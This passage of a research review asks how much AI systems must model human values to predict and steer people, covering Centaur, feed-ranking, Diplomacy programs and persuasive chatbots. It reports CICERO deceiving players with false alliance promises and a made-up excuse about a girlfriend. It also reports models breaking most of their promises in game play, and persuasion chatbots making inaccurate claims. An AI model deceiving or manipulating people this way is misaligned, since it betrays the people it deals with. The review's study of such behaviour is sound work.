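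Looking inside a person's head might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She has a very strong hand and calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is even better. These explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she was estimating Bob's hand from the cards or from his confidence. But this works only if the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean, and the parts of a human brain have no labels.

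A model trained on human writing can learn about preferences more easily, because people constantly write about which of their actions were mistakes. The theorem still applies, since writing is a kind of behaviour. If the woman writes to a friend that she should have worn her seatbelt, the letter is consistent with all five accounts. But a language model also has to predict the friend's reply, which is much more likely to mention carelessness than a desire for a head injury. The model can predict such replies by learning how people separate wants from mistakes, so it may learn their normative assumptions as facts about what people say.

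This would let a system give the ordinary account of the woman even if it never needed that account to predict how she drives. The system would also learn where people disagree. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people whom psychologists asked about a well-known puzzle involving gambles disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even if a model predicted all of these people accurately, the decision about whose assumptions to use would have to come from somewhere else.

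### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur, a system that predicts people's choices without specifying what they want or where they go wrong. They built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on 160 psychology experiments that they had transcribed into text. The data set, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees what each choice pays. Training scored the model only on how well it predicted the participants' responses, sensible or not.

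The researchers tested Centaur on a tenth of the participants, whom they had held back from training. Its average logarithmic score on their responses was −0.44, compared with −0.56 for specialized cognitive science models and −0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64, 57 and 56 percent for the responses people actually made. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also did better when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a game with two.

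In a separate test based on economic games, Centaur predicted human players correctly 64 percent of the time and an artificial player 35 percent of the time. The participants in the original study had also found the human players easier to predict.

In one example, Binz and colleagues found something close to a planner. Participants chose between two products on the basis of four expert ratings. The researchers used another language model to suggest the rule that participants were following, then used Centaur to find predictable choices that the rule had failed to predict. They arrived at a simple formula, a weighted mixture of two rules of thumb, which fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. The formula describes how people choose if they want the better product, and the researchers took that goal from the design of the experiment.

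Critics have questioned whether Centaur's predictions depend on understanding the tasks. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted participants' choices better than the specialized models did on all four tasks, and on two of them it did so even when it saw only the previous choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns, although it performed better with the original text than without it.

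Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this more widely by training fourteen smaller models on the same data. When the researchers hid what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, the models lost 75.7 percent of what they had learned and fell below chance, so previous choices alone could not explain their success. On new participants in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the researchers' reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. Larger models were clearly better on unfamiliar experiments. A small model can therefore be enough to predict people in situations much like those it was trained on, but new situations seem to require a larger one.

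Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur can predict a person's next choice well and still fail to reproduce how people play over many rounds, a weakness that matters more for steering. In one of their tasks, one slot machine pays out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the odds swap after fifty rounds. A program that always predicts the player will repeat her last choice will be right on most rounds, but if it plays by itself it may never switch. Centaur predicted individual rounds well, but when it played on its own it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people when it played another slot-machine task on its own, but Namazova and colleagues found that on that task it failed to reproduce how people's choices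 change with the number of rounds left. Someone planning several moves ahead needs to forecast whole sequences of choices, and can't correct the model with the person's real choice after every round.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticizes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur includes no mechanism for how people think. Oh and Gobet likewise say that such models don't explain how people make a choice. This is a serious shortcoming for a psychologist, but it may not matter for an instrumental predictor, which needs only the forecasts.

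Centaur is a limited test of how much an AI must learn about human values to predict people. It may internally represent something like wants and biases, and Binz and colleagues leave a closer look at its internal workings to future work. Many of the experiments also tell participants what to aim for, such as earning points or sorting shapes correctly, so a predictor has little need to work out what each person wants. Psych-101 largely lacks information about participants' ages, personalities and circumstances. Outside the laboratory, an AI would have to predict people who want different things and haven't been given a goal.

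## Feed-ranking algorithms: what a predictor of clicks learns

Social media companies have been predicting people in this way for years. When a user opens an app with no particular goal, a *feed-ranking algorithm* predicts which of the available posts she is most likely to react to. The company steers her by putting those posts at the top of her screen.

### Predict, weight, add, sort

*Engagement* means any action a user takes on a post, such as clicking, liking, replying or watching. For each post, a model estimates the probability that the user will take each of these actions. The algorithm multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Most large platforms rank mainly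 by predicted engagement, although the full formula often has hundreds of further terms, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

Suppose a platform has three posts to show a woman, and it weights a like at 1 and a reply or a two-minute pause at 10. The numbers are invented.

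| Post | Like | Reply | Long pause | Score | Would say she wants more like it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger insults her political party | 2% | 15% | 20% | 3.52 | 10% |
| Her sister's holiday photos | 60% | 5% | 5% | 1.60 | 90% |
| A recipe | 20% | 1% | 10% | 1.30 | 70% |

The insult ranks first, with a score of 0.02 + 1.5 + 2 = 3.52. All the forecasts may be correct. If she saw a hundred such insults, she would reply to about fifteen and still say, if asked, that she would rather not see them. Meta reports that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of that kind.

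This kind of training rewards knowledge of behaviour. A man who loves political arguments might have the same probabilities as the woman, so he would get the same ranking, and he would be glad of it.

### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured how far Twitter's ranking departed from what users said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who completed the study 1,730 times in total. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each participant. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, saying for each whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used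 Twitter. "Yes" scored 1, "indifferent" 0 and "no" −1.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much participants' averages varied). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about that side.

The differences in stated preference were smaller. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, with an average score of 0.526 against 0.507 for the chronological feed. For political tweets they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.519 to 0.465, although experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. A score of 0.465 is still almost halfway between "indifferent" and "yes", so people were willing to see most of the political tweets that the algorithm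 picked.

Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated, keeping the ten with the highest stated preference. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, and it made readers happier. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side but about the same amount towards the other. People may well say they want to see their opponents insulted. The survey didn't ask whether they would still want this after hearing those opponents out, which is a question about their idealized values.

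This reranking drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them chosen by the algorithm, so a platform with a larger pool might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

### The impulsive self and the reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that engagement can mislead even a company that only wants to make its users happy. It compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest hoped the host would take it away.

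In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user with two selves scrolls through a series of items. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item while it is still interested, and gives up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability *q*. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability *p*, which they call the "moreishness" of the content, the item hooks the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one whether or not the reflective self has had enough.

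The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. The impulsive self then keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs her *W* and gives her nothing. So, on average,

items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if the net value is at least zero. With *v* = 3 and *W* = 1, four feeds compare as follows.

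| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| Too moreish | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0, because she stays away |

She views five items on average in both the second feed and the third, but the third is worth seven times as much to her. The company couldn't tell them apart by collecting more sessions, because swapping *p* and *q* leaves the probability of every session length unchanged. A session is the sum of two random waits, and the swap only changes which comes first. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem similarly shows that different preferences can lie behind identical behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues also need a normative assumption, that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count.

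They prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing value if no content is very moreish (makes people want more of it) and all of it is about equally valuable. Otherwise it can fail, even when the content isn't moreish. For example, a long series of instructional videos may hold someone's attention longer than the one short video that would have told her what she needed.

Other kinds of behaviour reveal more about the reflective self. If a change leads to longer sessions among those who stay but fewer people open the app, the content has probably become more moreish. If people leave as soon as a reminder suggests a break, many of them probably already wanted to stop. But the second inference depends on the designer's belief that a reminder gives the reflective self a chance to act, and Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the data alone can't establish this. A company could also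 ask users how much time they had wanted to spend, since this can differ from what they did, as in the second feed, where the user wanted two items but viewed five.

### Whether people come back

People who regret their evenings on an app may eventually delete it. If a company judges its ranking system on *retention*, whether users keep coming back over months, predicting regret may therefore help the system score better. Cunningham and colleagues give two examples. For a random group of users, Facebook removed several quality measures from the ranking, including those that demoted clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

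These results show that measures of immediate engagement can miss something that matters to people later. In both cases, though, the companies defined low quality themselves, using classifiers and human raters. The ranking systems did not learn from retention what people regretted.

Such reversals also seem to be uncommon. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that changes rarely have opposite effects in the short and long run, with exceptions mostly involving content quality, pricing and aggressive charging in games. An analysis of 200 Netflix experiments found that decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95 percent of the time. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most last two weeks or less. A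 company that can try so many changes on real users can find out what keeps them scrolling without understanding why. An AI with only one chance to carry out a plan would have to rely more on its understanding of people.

Reversals may be rare because people seldom regret what they click on, or because they regret it and keep clicking. A smoker who wants to quit but keeps buying cigarettes still counts as a retained customer, and feeds may have many users like him. Cunningham and colleagues report that users whom platforms assigned to mostly chronological feeds spent less time on them and came back less, an effect that lasted for months or years. Engagement ranking therefore retains users better than chronological ranking, even though Milli and colleagues found that it chose political tweets people wanted less. Milli and colleagues had also expected the algorithm's tweets to make readers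 happier and less angry, because companies select algorithms that keep users coming back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

The two-selves model suggests why retention is a weak incentive. If the company in the example makes its feed more and more moreish, sessions grow longer until *p* passes 0.8, when the user suddenly quits. A company that could predict her perfectly would stop just short of that point. She would then view six items per visit, and the visits would be worth almost nothing to her. The company would need to know how much regret she will put up with, but not which feed she would choose for herself. Even this weak incentive depends on her accurately predicting how each visit will go. Someone who always expects to stay for five minutes but stays for an hour might never quit.

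### Asking people

The more direct remedy is to ask people what they want and train a model to predict their answers. If the platform in the first example adds the woman's predicted answer to the score with a weight of 1, the insult still comes first, with 3.62 points against 2.50 for her sister's photos. The photos overtake it only when the weight exceeds 2.4. So the system can correctly predict that she doesn't want the insult and still show it to her first, if the company sets the weight lower than that.

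In 2024, platforms often predicted people's survey answers poorly. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but the workshop's organizers knew of no clear public evidence of this.

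Companies have since published more encouraging results. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on viewers' answers to a question about how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's older rules classed a video as a match, viewers agreed 48.3 percent of the time, and the new model raised this to 63.2 percent. In a test with more than ten million users, adding the model's predictions to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4 percent, cut low ones by 6.84 percent and increased total engagement by 5.2 percent. Meta reported these figures itself, and the ratings probably improved partly because the model was trained to predict them. The ranking does seem to have moved closer to what people say interests them, though the woman might truthfully answer that an insult to her party matches her interest in politics.

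Survey answers depend heavily on the question. Participants in the 2024 workshop had often found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" got significantly different answers. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three questions, with about 60,000 to 76,000 answers to each from users in 18 countries. The questions asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return for more like it. Answers to the third best predicted whether people came back the next day, so the researchers built it into the ranking. In a 14-day experiment, retention and measures of content quality improved. The researchers favoured this survey question because it predicted behaviour. The question about whether the video was worth the time, which comes closer to asking about regret, predicted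 behaviour less well.

Some longer-term signals come from behaviour rather than from asking people. *Save, Revisit, Retain* describes a 2025 Pinterest experiment, with about 12 million users in each group, in which the company ranked images partly by whether people would come back to them. Over two months, clicks on images that people revisited within a week rose by 1.18 percent per user. Coming back to a saved picture is still behaviour, though it probably reveals more about someone than glancing at it once.

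Other recent systems describe a user's interests in words and let the user judge the description. In a survey of thousands of American users of a video platform, *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) found that over 80 percent thought a language model's label for their viewing was very or extremely accurate, while 71 percent had a strong interest in seeing more on that topic. *CLEAR* (2026) examined the inferred interests that users rejected. In 41 percent of cases, they had watched the content without a personal interest in it, and in another 29 percent the interest had passed. Letting users read and correct their inferred interests gives the system evidence about their stated values that their viewing history doesn't contain.

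Training on any of these surveys rewards a model for predicting what people say now, usually about a single video or topic. Broader judgments are much harder to use for training. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 about a major change to its ranking, their general well-being was no different from that of a group who had gone without the change for six months. Platforms also don't ask the woman what she would think of her feed after a year of reflection, so their training doesn't reward a model for predicting her answer.

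## Diplomacy-playing programs: how much human modelling winning required

In the board game Diplomacy, a player has to get her rivals to move their armies in ways that help her, even though they know she is trying to beat them. A feed-ranking algorithm, by contrast, only has to hold someone's attention. Each of seven players controls a European power on the eve of the First World War, and a player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Every turn, the players negotiate in private, two at a time, then reveal their written orders simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack, so two players who cooperate can take ground that neither could take alone. Promises aren't binding, and players often break them.

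If a game ends without a winner, a common scoring rule gives each player the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all the players' squares. The seven scores add up to 100 percent, so the average is 14.3 percent.

### DORA: learning without people

In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy that will at least break even on average against any opponent. A program can look for it by playing against itself, without studying people. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, quote a developer recalling that the Go program AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the corner openings people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Self-play has since worked in Stratego, where players hide their pieces' identities. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026)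 reports that the program Ataraxos beat the most decorated player in the game's history by fifteen wins to one, with four draws.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tried this approach on a version of Diplomacy in which players communicate only through their moves. Its program, DORA, used no human games and began with two randomly initialized neural networks, one to estimate how good a position was for each player and one to propose moves. DORA worked out an approximate equilibrium from the proposed moves, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. It then played those strategies against itself and trained both networks on the results.

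DORA easily beat top human players in a two-player variant, with an average score of 87 percent over 26 games. It did much worse with seven players. One copy of DORA scored 11.0 percent against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games, but one SearchBot scored only 1.1 percent against six DORAs. Even two versions of DORA from separate training runs played badly together. One copy of either version among six of the other scored at most 7.5 percent.

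Allies in Diplomacy have to coordinate their moves. Suppose France and Germany both want to drive England out of Belgium. France can attack with German support, or Germany can attack with French support, and either plan may work. If both send support and neither attacks, they gain nothing. The rules don't determine which plan to choose, so players rely on habits, and DORA had formed its habits by playing against itself. To do better among people, it needed to know how people usually behave in such positions.

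### Diplodocus: staying close to human play

One remedy is to train a network on human games until it can estimate how likely a person is to make each move. This *imitation policy*, written τ, also copies people's mistakes. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) combined it with planning by assuming that each player wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do. If π is the player's policy and *u*(π) its expected score given how the others play, the player maximizes

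*U*(π) = *u*(π) − λ *D*(π ‖ τ).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from τ:

*D*(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(*a*) ln[π(*a*)/τ(*a*)],

where the sum runs over the possible moves *a*. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the player favours moves that people rarely make. The weight λ sets how much a departure costs.

Suppose that in some position people support an ally 90 percent of the time and attack him 10 percent of the time. Supporting him leads to an expected score of 0.20 and attacking him to 0.21. A player who copies people averages 0.201, so she would gain 0.009 by always attacking. Her divergence from human play would then be ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, and the penalty is this divergence multiplied by λ. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, far more than the gain. If λ is 0.001, the penalty is 0.0023, and always attacking is better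 than copying people. In general, the best policy gives each move *a* a probability proportional to τ(*a*) multiplied by *e* to the power of *u*(*a*)/λ, where τ(*a*) is the probability that people choose the move and *u*(*a*) is its expected score. Here, that policy attacks about 11 percent of the time if λ is 0.1 and more than 99.9 percent of the time if λ is 0.001.

| Weight λ | Probability of attacking |
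|---|---|
| Very large | 10% |
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 23% |
| 0.001 | Over 99.9% |

A large weight therefore describes a player who acts mostly from habit, while a small one describes someone who cares almost only about the score. In tests on human games without negotiation, planning with a weight of 0.1 predicted people's moves as well as pure imitation did and played considerably better. Planning with a weight of 0.001 predicted people better and won more than planning with no penalty.

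*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, a program trained through self-play with this objective. Diplodocus models the other players as a mixture of types, whose weights on human habit range from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with a weight of 0.0001, so it follows human habit much less than it expects others to.

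The researchers ran a 200-game tournament without negotiation, with 62 people ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. The programs were two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and BRBot, which had learned the best replies to the imitation policy. Each program played 50 games. The rankings include the 43 people and programs that played at least five games.

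| Program | How it represents other players | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Human habits plus pursuit of the score | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a lower range of weights in training | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Human habits only | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | As players like itself | 13% | 32 |

The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. But it also beat BRBot by about ten points in a larger set of games among programs. The researchers attribute this to the imitation policy making blunders that people seldom make, so a program that relies on it completely will plan around mistakes that its opponents don't make. Adding a desire to win to the model corrects for this, much as Dennett's recipe would.

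DORA trained without any human games and still scored close to the average. So a program could play respectably against people without learning anything specific about them, but reaching the top seems to have required a model of human play.

### CICERO: predicting moves from messages

CICERO, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (*Science*, 2022), also negotiates in English. It combines a planner like Diplodocus's with a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games.

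CICERO predicts other players' moves with an imitation policy that takes both the conversation and the board as input. In one example, CICERO plays France and proposes a truce to end a fight with England. If England agrees to pull back, CICERO predicts an English retreat with 85 percent probability and begins to withdraw. If England replies that it can't trust France, CICERO predicts an attack with about 90 percent probability and keeps its armies on the coast. In a third version, England agrees on condition that France abandons two provinces, and CICERO keeps its armies there because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

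CICERO predicts a player's moves without explicitly judging whether the player's messages are lies. The imitation policy estimates what people do after sending such messages, and the planner shifts that estimate towards whatever would benefit the sender. The predictions also account for what each player knows. If CICERO and an ally are planning a joint attack, CICERO predicts the victim's moves assuming the victim hasn't heard about the plan.

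CICERO bases its messages on moves. The researchers labelled each message in the training data with the orders it implied for the sender and the recipient, which they called its *intents*, and trained the language model to produce the message from them. During a game, the planner supplies the intents. For itself, CICERO uses the move it currently plans to make. For the recipient, it considers only moves that player seems likely to make or would benefit from, and picks the one that is best for CICERO. It then writes a message consistent with those intents, such as a request for support. This is steering in the narrow sense, and it requires an estimate of what the other player might agree to. Further filters remove nonsense, messages that contradict the plan, and messages that would reveal too much.

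CICERO played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation rounds, against 82 people who hadn't been told that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8 percent, against 12.4 percent for its opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game.

### How much it deceived and persuaded

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described CICERO as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed its games and disagreed in *AI Deception*. In one game, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded it. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, after being offline for ten minutes, CICERO said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

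These messages were clearly deceptive in effect, but they don't show that CICERO had a detailed model of what its victims believed. A language model could pick up a line like the one about the girlfriend from human players who had left the keyboard. The false promise may have a similar origin. CICERO tied its messages to its real plan only for the current turn and used a model of typical human play for later turns, so it could make the promises people usually make without having planned to keep them.

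Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured deception and persuasion in 24 new games, of which CICERO won twenty. Before each negotiation, they recorded every player's planned moves. They counted a player as persuaded if she then made a move that someone had suggested and she hadn't planned. CICERO succeeded in 10.9 percent of its attempts to persuade people, while people succeeded with each other in 21.1 percent. It also broke commitments less often, in 0.76 percent of its messages to people, compared with 1.5 percent of messages between people. These rates are rough, because about half of the broken commitments that the researchers' software flagged were false alarms. The software also missed betrayals that developed over long conversations, which are the kind that concerned Park and colleagues.

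The players in these games knew programs were taking part and became good at spotting them. They thought 14.4 percent of CICERO's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from people. Distrust of machines may therefore explain some of CICERO's weakness at persuasion.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of CICERO, three of which could send messages in each game. Sending meaningful messages earned at most about 0.2 more supply centres than sending random ones from old games, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia earned 2.8 more supply centres. Messages might matter more to human opponents, who could refuse to work with someone who talks nonsense. Still, CICERO seems to have won mostly through its choice of moves, and it persuaded people half as well as they persuaded each other.

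### Later language models

Newer programs rely more on general-purpose language models. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model, fine-tuned to choose Diplomacy moves, that surpassed CICERO with 1.5 percent as much training data. That data came from other programs' searches for equilibria and may already have contained information about people, so the result doesn't show that the task needs little such information. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found that even small general-purpose models could play complete games with negotiation. They broke 60 to 78 percent of their promises to support or attack. Their opponents were other models, so the results provide little evidence of their skill with people.

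A more recent comparison, *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), did include people and used another game of conquest and negotiation. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 percent of games and people won 41.5 percent from the same starting positions, a statistical tie. The study's reference programs, which also used language models, won 22.0 percent. A general-purpose model may already have much of the knowledge of human conventions that DORA lacked, because it was trained on so much human writing.

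### The rules supply the goals

Meta's developers built all three programs to plan as if every player wants supply centres. They took this goal from the rules, so they didn't have to infer it from behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the developers already had the reward and needed to learn only the planner, which they represented by human habits and the weight λ. The difficulty the theorem identifies arises when both the reward and the planner are unknown.

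Human players also have other motives. One may attack a neighbour out of spite after a betrayal, even if it loses him centres, while another may stay loyal to an ally because she enjoys his company. CICERO could pick up such motives only as patterns in what people tend to do after particular moves and messages. It won even though, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues acknowledge, it considered only how a message would affect moves in the current turn, not the relationship over the rest of the game. This limitation might matter more in longer negotiations, where players would have time to form attachments and grudges.

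Knowing the players' goals also made the calculations possible. Self-play could estimate the value of a position because the rules define winning. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) used CICERO's value estimates to flag proposals that were likely to be deceptive. Outside games, a predictor isn't given people's goals. If a homeowner turns down a generous offer, she may be holding out for more money, she may dislike the buyer, or she may not want to leave the house where her children grew up. A larger offer would work only in the first case, and a program couldn't calculate what she stood to gain without some idea of her reason. Persuading people on real political questions poses the same problem, since listeners may disagree about what counts as a good outcome.

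## Persuasive chatbots: what changing people's minds required

Suppose two people oppose building houses on the green belt, the protected countryside around British cities. One loves walking there, and the other fears that new houses would lower the price of his own. Learning that much of the land is farmland closed to walkers might persuade the first person but wouldn't persuade the second. A persuader who knows which of them she is talking to seems to have a large advantage. Researchers have tried to measure this advantage by giving chatbots information about some listeners but not others.

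### The levers of persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a language model instructed to argue for it, and rated their agreement again. The experiments used 19 models, from very small ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and 707 statements on subjects such as housing, immigration and strikes. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final ratings with those of a control group that nobody had tried to persuade.

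| What the researchers changed | Gain in persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| Sending the reply that another model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.32 |
| The same method (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |

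The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the researchers attribute the difference to *post-training*, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. They also tried their own post-training, using 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much a reply would change a listener's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive, much as a feed-ranking algorithm picks a post. This made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most persuasive conversations had no reliable effect on their persuasiveness.

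Of eight prompts, the one that asked for facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to connect its case to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, worked less well than the plain instruction.

The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to show the model the listener's first rating and her written explanation of it. The other two added nine more facts about her, such as her age, her party and how much the issue mattered to her, and used all this information in training or in choosing replies. None of the three methods increased persuasion by more than one point.

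The number of factual claims mattered much more. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points, and the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between conditions. An automated fact-checker rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, but only 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods don't seem to have helped, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive.

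Even without a file on someone, a chatbot could respond to what he revealed in conversation. A man worried about the price of his house, for example, may well mention it in his first message. The small gain from personalization in the experiments is therefore only what a file adds to what people reveal anyway. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message, perhaps partly because the chatbot could respond to the listener, although a conversation also has room for more claims.

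### A debate in which personal facts seemed to help

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, reported a much larger benefit. They recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute written debates against another person or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2 percent higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than those who debated a person without them. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 21.9 percent higher than with a person, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

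Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal information isolates the effect of that information. The article originally called the difference statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew the claim because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personal information increased the odds of reaching a given level of agreement by 48.7 percent. If a participant had an even chance of reaching that level without personalization, personalization would raise the chance to about 60 percent, with a plausible range from 49 to 69.

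The two studies may therefore not conflict. If the benefit in the debates is real, their design could explain it. The instructions limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't rely on making many claims and had to choose its arguments well. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the personal facts influenced which issues it raised, since its writing style hardly changed. According to an earlier working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), they also excluded questions that people couldn't debate without looking up data. Finally, participants argued for randomly assigned sides, so their messages may have revealed less about their own views than an ordinary conversation would.

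Other experiments on tailoring have had mixed results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than unmatched ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), tailored appeals raised larger donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so misjudging someone may make a persuader less effective than knowing nothing about them.

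### Answering a believer's own evidence

Tailoring can also mean answering the reasons a person gives. Many psychologists think people hold on to conspiracy theories because the theories meet psychological needs that evidence can't satisfy. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested another explanation, that believers had never seen counterevidence strong and specific enough to answer their own case. In the experiments, 2,190 believers described a theory and the evidence that convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the checked claims true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, so the persuasion didn't depend on falsehoods.

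The model needed each believer's argument, which the believer supplied, but apparently not the motive behind it. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton objects that most participants still believed afterwards, and that the longings that led them to these theories remain. If he is right, those longings may draw the same people to another theory later.

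### Debate champions and canvassers

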